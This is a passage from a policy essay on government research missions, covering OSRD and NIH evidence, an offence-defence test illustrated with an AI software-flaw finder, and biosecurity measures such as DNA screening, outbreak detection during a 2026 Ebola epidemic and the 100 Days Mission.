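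Research on the Second World War shows more favourable economic effects. The US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to direct civilian science towards military problems, and it signed more than 2,200 contracts for work on technologies including radar, rockets and antibiotics. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat matched these contracts to patent records. They compared counties and technologies that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received little, before and after the war, and compared American patenting with patenting abroad. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their working paper, reports that by 1970 American patenting in the supported technologies was more than 50 per cent higher than in Britain and France. In communications and electronics, counties with twice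 as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65 per cent more manufacturing employment in the 1970s.

The places that received the money were already more inventive than others. Gross responds, in the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), that they had not been pulling ahead before the war. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, patenting had been stable for about ten years. It roughly doubled during the war, fell back afterwards and then began a long rise that did not occur in the state's other counties. The comparison with Britain and France is less persuasive, because the war had damaged both countries' economies. Sampat also warned against generalising from what was probably the largest sudden increase in federal research funding in American history.

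OSRD and NASA both directed research towards a practical goal, so direction alone cannot explain why OSRD seems to have had wider effects. The technology may be part of the reason. Microwave radar was a new field with many later uses in electronics, whereas the moon programme mostly combined existing technology. If so, a government can't count on unplanned benefits to justify a mission, and a protective mission should be worth its cost for the protection alone.

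Medical research shows what ordinary grants can do. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Committees score each application, and each institute funds applications from the best score down until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so luck largely decides which of them win. Suppose ten applications in one research area fall close to the cut-off. About five should succeed, so if seven do, the area has received a windfall of two grants. Azoulay and colleagues added up these windfalls and looked at what private firms patented afterwards.

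An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. This figure is net of any private research that the public money replaced. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. That makes grants a good way to prepare for threats nobody has identified yet, but an unreliable way to get a particular antiviral drug by a particular date. A mission may do better at hitting one target, but these studies can't show whether it does, because one measured local output and the other counted patents.

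A separate dispute concerns the effect of public research spending on whole economies. Ciaffi and colleagues analysed American data from 1947 to 2018 and found that this spending raises output for a long time and encourages firms to spend more on their own research. They were defending an earlier paper by Deleidi and Mazzucato. Boysen-Hogrefe's *Is the supermultiplier currently nil?* had repeated that paper's analysis and found that the result depended on the choice of data transformation and years. The new results support public research but provide little support for missions in particular, because the earlier paper had used military research to represent mission-oriented spending, and Ciaffi and colleagues find that civil research has statistically similar effects.

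### From a superpower's budget to a middle power's

In the mid-1960s NASA received more than 0.7 per cent of American economic output, and at its peak the programme employed over 400,000 people, most of them at contractors. K-Moonshot's 500 billion won, which covers twelve missions, is only about 0.02 per cent of South Korea's annual output. A middle power should not expect spending on K-Moonshot's scale to create new industrial regions, as OSRD seems to have done.

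A small budget also limits how many approaches a government can try at once. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) describes how OSRD paid for parallel efforts on its most uncertain and valuable problems. If, for illustration, each approach has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent with two approaches and 76 per cent with four. A middle power that splits its money among twelve missions may be able to fund only one approach in each, so it would probably do better with fewer missions and more approaches to each.

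Some of the evidence applies more readily to middle powers. Ciaffi and colleagues cite their own earlier work on the G7 and on 15 OECD countries, which also found that government research spending raises output more than other public spending does. This suggests that the benefits are not limited to the United States, though this work, too, covers research in general and not missions. The NIH estimate is for an extra $10 million, which any middle power can afford. But the United States has a huge drug industry ready to use the results, and in a smaller country foreign firms would probably take out more of the patents. That would matter a lot if the aim is to build an industry, but less if the aim is protection and the foreign firms will sell the country any resulting vaccines.

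OSRD's working methods cost far less than its research did. According to Gross and Sampat, it chose problems with the armed forces, who would use the results, and weighed what they wanted against what was feasible. It invested in production before it knew whether a product would work, and sent scientists to the front to train the users. A middle power can copy much of this if it has a public body that wants the product. Gross and Sampat doubt that the model would work as well for climate change or a pandemic, where many firms and individuals must implement the solution and politics is more divided.

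### When to choose a mission

None of these studies compares a mission with a prize, a regulation or a purchase for the same goal, so any rule for choosing among them rests partly on judgement. A sensible approach is to identify what is preventing the country from getting the protection it wants. The table applies this approach to flood warnings.

| Main obstacle | Instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
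| A good product exists, but the agency doesn't have it | Buy it | License a proven forecasting model |
| People could act, but rules or incentives stop them | Regulation | Require phone networks to carry flood warnings |
| Nobody yet knows how to solve the problem | Ordinary grants | Study why some floods are so hard to predict |
| Success is easy to test, and many teams can afford to try | Prize | Reward the first model to beat the official forecast by a set margin |
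| A solution is in sight but needs research, data, rules and a buyer together | Mission | Warn every household on a flood plain six hours ahead by 2030 |

A government should consider simpler instruments first, because a mission takes years to organise and ties up scarce staff. Buying an existing product also avoids most of the technical risk. Sweden's housing programme shows why a government should look at the rules before it sets a target. If Henrekson and colleagues are right about rent control, changing the law might have done more to ease the shortage than building another million homes. The War on Cancer shows the risk of setting a deadline before the science is ready, when grants would have kept more lines of research open. With a prize, the government pays only for success, but few teams can pay for clinical trials in the hope of winning, so prizes suit cheap software better than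 vaccines.

A mission is most likely to be worthwhile when its target is narrow, experts can describe at least one credible way to reach it, and a named customer has agreed to use the result. The evidence for a narrow target is the 49-mission review, which is weak on this point, and Nelson's argument about clear paths. The evidence for a customer is mainly OSRD. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, had both a narrow target and a committed customer. It backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before the trials had finished, and Gross and Sampat consider it largely successful. They also note that nobody ran an equivalent programme for tests, treatments or contact tracing, so a narrow mission can succeed and still leave large gaps in a country's protection.

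This rule is hard to reconcile with the UK's requirement that its AI for Science missions depend on a scientific breakthrough. Apollo succeeded largely by combining existing technology, and the War on Cancer failed largely because the necessary science did not exist. The requirement therefore steers ministers towards problems for which a deadline is least useful. It does not apply to the AI Biosecurity Lab. Ministers could turn the Lab's work on earlier detection into a mission if a public health agency specified how many days' warning it needed and committed to running the detectors, so that the deadline applied to the agency as well as the researchers.

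## Testing whether a mission helps defenders more than attackers

A mission can have a narrow target, a credible plan and a committed customer and still leave people less safe, because attackers may get more out of the result than defenders do. The audit put an offence mark on four of the thirteen South Korean and British missions, but only as a reason to look more closely. A closer look can follow five questions, in this order:

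1. What harm should the mission reduce?
2. Who would gain a capability that they don't already have?
3. How fast could attackers and defenders each use it?
4. Do defenders have to cover every weak point when attackers need only one?
5. Can the government share the result with defenders and keep it from attackers?

The order saves work because an assessor can usually stop once it is clear who gains, as with a flood forecast, which hardly anyone could use to hurt people. For a harder case, suppose a middle power is considering a mission to build an AI tool that reads the code of widely used software and finds security flaws. Software companies would use it to repair the flaws, and criminals would use it to break in.

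### What harm, and who gains

No technology favours attackers or defenders in every situation. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A tool that finds software flaws might favour defenders when criminals try to steal patient records from hospitals that update their software every week, but favour attackers when a foreign state tries to shut down a power grid whose operators seldom update anything. A target such as "make the country's computers safer" is therefore too vague to assess, whereas "halve the number of hospitals that lose patient records to criminals by 2030" identifies the harm, the victims and the attackers.

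Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied who benefits when scientists publish research that people could misuse. Their reasoning also applies to missions, which usually produce papers, software and trained people. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the new knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A leading intelligence agency would gain little from the flaw finder because it can already find flaws, and a petty thief would gain little because they could not use a list of them. An organised criminal group with a few competent programmers might gain a lot.

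Defenders differ in the same way. The largest software companies already have good tools, and a small clinic with no technical staff could not run a new one. The most important comparison is between capable criminals and the medium-sized companies and public bodies that could use the tool but not build it.

The argument that criminals will soon get a similar tool from somewhere else is a poor defence of a government's mission, because a mission to build something that is coming anyway adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

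### How fast each side can act

New knowledge helps defenders only if a remedy exists and they can distribute it cheaply. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the repair automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher's 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. For some viruses, such as HIV, decades of work have not produced a vaccine.

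Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more often than publishing software flaws does.

Even with software, defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the race between defenders and attackers mathematically. Each flaw stays open until defenders discover it and then joins a queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers gather around it, and each one may draw in others. The average number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity (the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws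 appear) both exceed the attackers' growth rate. Otherwise, the average becomes infinite, because a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract enormous numbers of attackers.

In the model, AI can make things worse even if it improves attack and defence by the same factor. This can happen when AI speeds up the recruitment of attackers but not their departure. Suppose, in invented units, that attackers recruit others at a rate of 5 and leave at a rate of 4, so their number grows at a rate of 1, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 2.5. If AI doubles recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, their growth rate rises to 6 and overtakes the discovery rate, which rises only to 5.

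The model can also guide how a mission splits its budget between finding flaws and repairing them. For a fixed total of discovery and repair capacity, defenders do best when the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity. With a total of 10 units and new flaws arriving at a rate of 2, that means 4 units for discovery and 6 for repair, 4 of which are spare. Paying only for a better flaw finder would achieve little once repair became the slower step. These results are theoretical, and the infinite averages depend on attackers continuing to multiply. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which attackers gradually lose interest.

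Defenders may not adopt AI at all. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI makes both attacks and the arrival of new flaws four times faster while defenders work as before, and the expected number of open flaws rises substantially. Criminals can start using a new tool the day they get it, but a hospital may first need a budget, a contract and staff training.

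### One gap is enough, or is it?

An attacker needs to find only one gap, which is why people often argue that attackers have a built-in advantage. If a defender secures each of 100 weak points with 99 per cent reliability, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But an attack usually takes several steps, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that each step is an opportunity to detect it. If an intruder needs five steps and the defender has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, the intruder gets through unnoticed only about 17 per cent of the time.

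*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists other supposed advantages for attackers: repairs are slow and costly, attackers can afford to fail repeatedly, and defenders have to keep their systems running. The study tested AI agents in live contests in which teams attack and defend computers at the same time. When successful defence also required keeping services available, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This is a counterexample to the idea that attackers always win, but it doesn't prove the two sides are equal. The contests also used agents from 2025, which are much weaker than today's.

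Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that as investment grows, the balance between attack and defense can shift from favoring one side to favoring the other. Earlier scholars often described the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio may change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is easy to walk around, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

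They apply the idea to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has F flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has missed any given flaw with probability (F − D)/F, so the attacker can expect to hold A × (F − D)/F zero days. The results for a program with ten flaws and two equally capable sides are as follows.

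| Flaws each side finds | Expected flaws known only to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, better tools help the attacker because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the defender by leaving fewer that only the attacker has found. When the defender finds them all, none remain for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps along a front that larger armies can fill.

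Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern. Fully protecting any one point must stop attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to protect every point fully. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. The attacker's success must depend on success at the individual points, so an attack that fails everywhere achieves nothing.

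Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. If each interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, an average of two missiles out of ten get through, or twenty out of a hundred. A ship cannot surround itself completely with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides add missiles and interceptors.

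This pattern means that a moderately good flaw finder that everyone can use could leave a middle power with a small budget worse off than no flaw finder, even if an excellent one would make it safer. The danger comes from both sides improving together. If only the defender improves, finding eight flaws while the attacker still finds five, the expected number of zero days drops from 2.5 to 1.

The model is deliberately simple, and its omissions could shift the result either way. It assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas AI coding assistants can introduce them. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, although automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They are more confident about the long term, provided that defenders eventually find most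 flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

### Sharing the result selectively

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers, sets out three ways to give defenders better access to AI than attackers have. For low-risk tools, a developer can promote access for everyone, which encourages adoption but also helps criminals. For riskier tools, a developer can manage access by checking who users are and limiting what each may do, which takes a lot of administration and slows adoption. For the most dangerous tools, a developer can deny access by default and admit only a few trusted defenders, so most organisations never get the tool.

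Restricting access to a model can at best delay attackers. They can steal the best models, build their own or use freely available ones that are slightly behind. If a developer withholds a tool from all defenders, those defenders may face attackers who have something equivalent. But a fully public defensive tool can teach attackers how to get around it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a University of Washington model that both writes fake news articles and detects them. When the researchers used the detector to filter out the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The same could happen with software that screens for fraud or dangerous pathogens.

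One of the schemes in *Asymmetry by Design* looks particularly suitable for a government: the owner of a powerful system keeps it under tight control and uses it to test other organisations' defences. A public agency could use such a system to find flaws in hospital software and send each hospital a list of its own. The hospitals would need no AI expertise, and criminals would not get the tool. But somebody would still have to repair the flaws, and the agency's records of them would be valuable to thieves.

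### A checklist for AI systems

The five questions apply to any technology. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) proposes a taxonomy of six elements that influence whether an AI system does more to threaten society or protect it. The taxonomy covers effects on society as a whole, not on one attacker and one defender.

| Element | What it covers | What to check for the flaw finder |
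|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | How many kinds of task the system can do, and how well | Does it only find flaws, or also write code to exploit them? |
| Accessibility and control | Who may use it, at what cost and in what ways | Can anyone download it, or only vetted companies? |
| Adaptability | How easily people can modify it or transfer its knowledge to another system | Could a criminal retrain it to attack a bank? |
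| Proliferation, diffusion and release | How its makers distribute it, and how easily it runs elsewhere | Does it need a data centre or just a laptop? |
| Safeguards and mitigations | Built-in refusals, monitoring and audits | Would the operator notice a user scanning other people's systems? |
| Sociotechnical context | International tensions and the strength of regulation | Must companies repair the flaws they learn about? |

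The elements affect one another. Corsi and colleagues regard access as a likely bottleneck, because tight control limits both the good and the harm people can do with even a very capable system. A system that is easy to modify is also harder to keep safe, because users can remove its safeguards.

The taxonomy's main weakness is that it cannot show whether defenders or attackers would benefit more. Corsi and colleagues illustrate it with disinformation, and most of the capabilities they discuss help both sides. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health claims that fool doctors, but it can also catch subtle errors in other people's claims. Corsi and colleagues accept that the taxonomy's elements still need measurable indicators. For now it works best as a checklist, so that assessors don't overlook, say, the possibility that criminals could retrain the tool.

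### A formula with a break-even point

A simple formula combines the answers:

**N = d·B − u·H**

N is the mission's net yearly effect on losses. B is the loss the tool would avert each year if every defender who needed it used it, and d is the deployment share, from 0 to 1. H is the harm the tool would add each year if attackers used it fully, and u is the share of that full use they achieve. B and H include only effects that would not have happened without the mission. Identifying the harm and the people who gain helps estimate B and H, while speed and selective sharing mostly affect d and u. The number of gaps defenders must close affects both the benefit and the harm.

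Suppose the flaw finder could avert £400 million of losses a year if every organisation that needs it used it, and add £150 million of harm a year if attackers used it fully. Criminals adopt it quickly, so u is 0.8 and the added harm is £120 million. If only 20 per cent of the organisations that need the tool use it, they avert £80 million of losses, and N is −£40 million. At 30 per cent N is zero, and at 60 per cent it is +£120 million. The same tool can therefore do net harm or net good, depending on how many defenders adopt it.

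Setting N to zero gives the break-even deployment share, d = u·H/B, which is 0.3 here. If the government halved criminals' use of the tool, u would fall to 0.4 and the break-even share to 0.15. If H were greater than £500 million, even full deployment would not break even at the original u.

H should also allow for rare disasters. If the tool created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack costing £100 billion, it would add £100 million to the expected annual harm. That would raise H to £250 million and the break-even share from 0.3 to 0.5. An assessor can easily leave out such an attack because it has never happened.

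Since d and u change over time, a government should calculate N for each year. If deployment grows from 0.1 in the first year to 0.3 in the second and 0.5 in the third while u stays at 0.8, N is −£80 million, zero and +£80 million, for a total of zero. If only defenders had the tool in the first year, the total would be +£120 million. A head start like this could be worth more than a technically better tool.

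The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that losses fall in proportion to deployment and that attackers do as much harm however many people have protection. The first few users could matter more than the rest, since one large software supplier that repairs its products may protect millions of customers. If attackers can harm only organisations without the tool, the added harm becomes (1 − d)·u·H and the break-even share falls to about 0.23. The formula also omits the mission's cost and any ordinary benefits, so it can't be used to rank missions. A government that counted only losses at home could get a positive N from a tool that does most of its damage abroad.

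### What is known about AI for resilience

Real values for B and H are hard to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts and found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI. They sort these measures by whether they resist a shock (make it less likely or less severe), absorb it (keep essential services going), help people recover, or adapt society so that it is less vulnerable next time.

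According to Bengio and colleagues, AI could spot unusual activity on a network, speed up work on medicines against biological threats, improve disaster forecasts and convert old, vulnerable code into safer forms. But they also warn that research meant to strengthen defence can end up helping attackers. Their examples include tools that find software flaws, and software that helps a government analyse large amounts of data but could also be used for surveillance. One study they cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

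Their four functions suggest a way to keep H low, though nobody seems to have tested it. Tools that help people absorb a shock or recover from it are usually much less useful to attackers than tools that search for weaknesses. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a hospital can restore its records from an offline copy. For such a tool, H is close to zero, so N is positive at almost any deployment share. B may be smaller too, though, because the attack still happens.

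AI that specialises in defence may also help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes steering the balance towards safety among its goals, often by developing such systems. As with other protective technology, companies have little reason to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems came to at most £4 million, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. With so little money in the field, even a middle power could make a noticeable difference, but the lack of evidence makes it easier to fund something useless or harmful.

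### Can anyone foresee how people will use a technology?

All of these estimates depend on foresight, which has a poor record. Sandberg gives two examples. When asked whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, its inventor, Hiram Maxim, replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated it and used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has if even Cold War censors could miss something so important.

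Experts can misjudge a technology even after armies have adopted it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence. The result was years of trench warfare. A technology can therefore favour defenders in the military sense and still lead to far more deaths, so a test that considered only the offence-defence balance could have approved the machine gun.

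Sandberg's answer is that foresight often fails but not always. It is fairly obvious that solar power does more good than harm and that a new long-lived poison does the opposite. Sandberg describes three situations in which prediction is easier:

- **The risk comes from a defining feature of the technology.** Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.
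- **The technology improves in small steps.** People can then extend what they know from earlier versions. As the cost of reading DNA kept falling, it became possible to predict that keeping one's genome private would be nearly impossible.
- **The technology spreads slowly or under control.** People can watch what it does and respond, as they did with car safety.

Sandberg adds that the protective technology should act directly on the problem, and preferably improve on something that already works. Quantum-safe encryption meets these conditions well. The threat that a large quantum computer would pose to present-day encryption is well known, and the new methods address exactly that threat. The flaw finder meets the conditions only in part. Its main risk follows directly from its purpose, and engineers can learn from earlier tools, but software can spread worldwide in a day.

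General-purpose AI meets the conditions poorly. It is defined by its ability to do many different things, which doesn't imply any particular harm. It has spread faster than the personal computer did, and by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. Small steps in training also don't always lead to small steps in ability. Bengio and colleagues describe emergent capabilities, which are hard to predict even with full information about how developers trained the model. Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies a poor fit for differential development because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good and bad.

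Some effects are still predictable. Sandberg's example of steady improvement is the large language model, whose use in scams people could foresee from earlier software. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects of expanding an existing capability are easier to predict than those of a new one, because new weapons lead to new tactics that both sides discover by trial and error. A government can reasonably forecast what happens when criminals send ten times as many deceptive emails, but not what they will do with an ability that no model has yet shown.

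The test is therefore more reliable for a specific tool than for a general-purpose model. If a mission builds a flaw finder on a model that anyone can already buy, the assessor needs to estimate only how much the new tool adds to the existing danger. South Korea's physical AI mission is harder to assess because it targets general-purpose models. Any value of N for it would be close to a guess, so a government that published one should give a wide range and expect to revise it.

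## Biosecurity missions

A biosecurity mission can intervene at several points to protect people from a dangerous pathogen. DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, laboratories can detect outbreaks early, filters can clean shared air, and vaccines and drugs can protect people who are exposed anyway. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is starting with early detection and medicines. AI helps far more at some points than at others, and the slowest step is often one that computing can't speed up, such as collecting samples or waiting for trial results.

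### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it to them. Before turning the digital sequence into physical DNA, a company that screens its orders compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and, if the order is worrying, checks who the customer is.

AI makes the comparison harder, because protein-design software can produce a sequence that looks unfamiliar but may work much like a known toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that the screening tools DNA companies use could not reliably detect harmful proteins redesigned with freely available AI software. The researchers ran the test entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Developers then repaired the tools, and the repaired versions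 caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Defenders can apparently keep up if somebody keeps testing the tools, and a middle power could easily afford to fund this testing.

Getting every company to screen its orders is a harder problem than making the screening accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 out of 100 companies screen and each catches 97 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who picked a company at random would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, but one who found a company that didn't screen would succeed every time. A legal duty to screen would therefore probably achieve more than a mission to improve the screening software.

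Research funders can act before the law changes. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* (Shallcross and Hebbeler) describes the first biosecurity policy of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development. Among other things, CEPI expects the teams it funds to be responsible when buying synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. A government could attach the same condition to every biology grant at almost no cost.

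### Finding an outbreak early

In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo suffered the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. By 29 November the authorities had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire virus that caused the larger West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

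Doctors suspected Ebola early on, but samples tested negative, as did more samples a couple of weeks later. *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (MSF Access, 2026) explains that the test health workers had used most widely in past outbreaks detects only the Zaire virus. Officials eventually sent samples to a specialised laboratory in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, which found the Bundibugyo virus. Michigan Public (2026), an American radio station, reported that the mistake caused a delay of about a month. Forty-five days into the emergency, clinics still had no approved test for this virus that they could run themselves, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) in *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45*.

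AI is already useful for finding early signs of an outbreak in news and health reports. *Virus Intelligence & Strategic Threat Assessment* describes a collaboration involving CEPI that combines AI with expert judgement for this purpose. But a warning is of little use if nobody can confirm it. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that the virus circulated undetected for months, and that an open surveillance programme called BEACON had flagged four earlier clusters of haemorrhagic fever in the region. The cause of those clusters is still unresolved, and only laboratory work on the samples could show whether they had anything to do with Bundibugyo.

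Genetic sequencing can reduce the risk of testing for the wrong virus, because it can read all the genetic material in a sample. Software then sorts millions of fragments by the organism they probably came from, and AI may help to recognise fragments from a virus that nobody has catalogued. Hospitals can sequence samples from patients with unexplained illness, and cities can sequence wastewater, which also carries pathogens from people who never see a doctor, though in extremely diluted form.

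If one fragment in a billion comes from the new virus, a machine that reads a billion fragments will find one on average, but it has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. Reading three billion cuts that chance to 5 per cent. Better AI can't recognise a fragment that the machine never read, so the money may do more good if spent on more sequencing at more sites.

A detection mission for the AI Biosecurity Lab could set a target for the whole process, such as enabling any regional hospital to identify an unexplained virus within 48 hours by 2030. To meet it, the Lab would have to work on couriers, laboratory staff and supplies as well as software.

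### Cleaner indoor air

Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps can work against an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. They are also of almost no use to attackers, so the harm term in the formula for a mission's net effect is close to zero. But they would do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids.

A modest reduction in spread can stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, and 60 per cent of those infections happen through shared indoor air. If cleaner air prevents half of the indoor infections, the average falls to 1.05 and the outbreak still grows slowly. If it prevents 60 per cent of them, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks.

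It is uncertain whether real buildings can achieve reductions of that size. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) tested ultraviolet lamps in a randomised trial in four Australian care homes. The lamps made no significant difference to respiratory infections on the trial's main measure, although the total number of infections over the whole trial was modestly lower. One explanation may be that residents also infect each other in places without lamps. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect in schools or offices, but it is a reason to run more trials before installing lamps in every public building.

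AI adds little to clean indoor air beyond adjusting ventilation to the number of people in a room. The UK's AI for Science missions depend on an AI breakthrough, so clean air would probably never qualify as a mission. It is better suited to building regulations and public purchasing, after a few good trials.

### What happened in the first hundred days

The best-known target for vaccines is the 100 Days Mission. CEPI proposed in 2021 that the world should be able to develop and authorise a safe, effective vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Governments have since taken up a wider version that also includes tests and treatments, and IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks all three. In its strategy for 2027 to 2031, CEPI (2026) cites an estimate that meeting this target for Covid-19 could have saved about 8 million lives.

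The Bundibugyo epidemic tested the idea in practice. Most of the timings below come from *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, by two CEPI staff members, Lurie and Kelland (2026).

| Step | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| International emergency declared | 12 days (138 in the West African epidemic) | First cases reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) |
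| CEPI's laboratory, trial and manufacturing networks activated | 3 days | International emergency |
| Funding awarded for three vaccines | Within 2 weeks | International emergency |
| First volunteers vaccinated in safety trials | 80 days | First case reported in the country |
| Efficacy trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine begins | 199 days | National declaration on 15 May |

The early steps were fast. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of the University of Oxford's vaccine. But no vaccine against the virus had been approved by day 100, and a trial to find out whether one worked was only starting on day 199, around four months after the first safety trials.

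Some of that time is hard to avoid, because researchers have to follow volunteers after vaccination and experts have to review the results. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) reports that its expert groups recommended the two new vaccines for the trial in early November. Congolese regulators also had to approve the Oxford vaccine. The trial enrols contacts of people with confirmed infections, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Researchers therefore depend on health workers to test patients and trace their contacts. Lurie and Kelland say this public health work is far from robust enough to support a vaccine rollout. They also warned in August that CEPI needed another $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delaying the late-stage trials.

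The official clock "starts only once you have detected and characterized a threat", as CEPI's director of strategy put it in *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026), so it leaves out any delay before then. If a virus spreads for three months before anyone identifies it, a vaccine that arrives on time still comes more than six months after the outbreak began. For a country deciding what to fund next, a month saved on detection may be worth more than a month saved on vaccine design, because earlier detection also lets doctors isolate patients and trace contacts sooner.

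### The UK's 100-day drug mission

The UK's first AI for Science mission aims to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030", meaning drugs ready for their first test in people. The 100 Days Mission goes further, aiming for a product to have passed its trials and be in use within 100 days.

| Stage | What happens | Before "trial-ready"? |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Scientists choose a protein that a drug should act on | Yes |
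| Drug design | Chemists find a molecule that binds to the protein, then improve it | Yes |
| Preclinical testing | Researchers use cells, animals or computer models to check whether the drug seems safe enough to try in people | Yes |
| Clinical trials | Doctors test safety, dose and benefit in people | No |
| Approval | A regulator weighs the evidence | No |
| Manufacture and delivery | Companies make the drug and health services get it to patients | No |

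The UK government expects AI to help in all three of the early stages. AI agents could search the scientific literature and genetic data for promising proteins. Other models could predict how strongly a molecule binds, how the body absorbs and breaks it down, and whether it is toxic. The government is also spending £30 million on a research hub for better preclinical tests, partly to reduce the use of animals. It also intends to speed up clinical trials, but in the mission it promises only to "contribute to deploying new treatments faster", without a numerical target.

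The target also does not specify when the 100 days begin. A team that starts with a well-studied protein and a large library of molecules has a much easier task than one that starts with an unknown virus. If ministers want the mission to count towards pandemic preparedness, they should measure the 100 days from when scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence.

### OpenBind

The mission draws on OpenBind, a project the government announced in June 2025, five months before the mission. OpenBind measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. It is modelled on the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of more than 170,000 structures that scientists had contributed over about fifty years. No comparable archive exists for proteins with drugs attached. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data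 and model release marks a milestone* (2026) attributes AI's "muted" effect on drug discovery so far mainly to this shortage.

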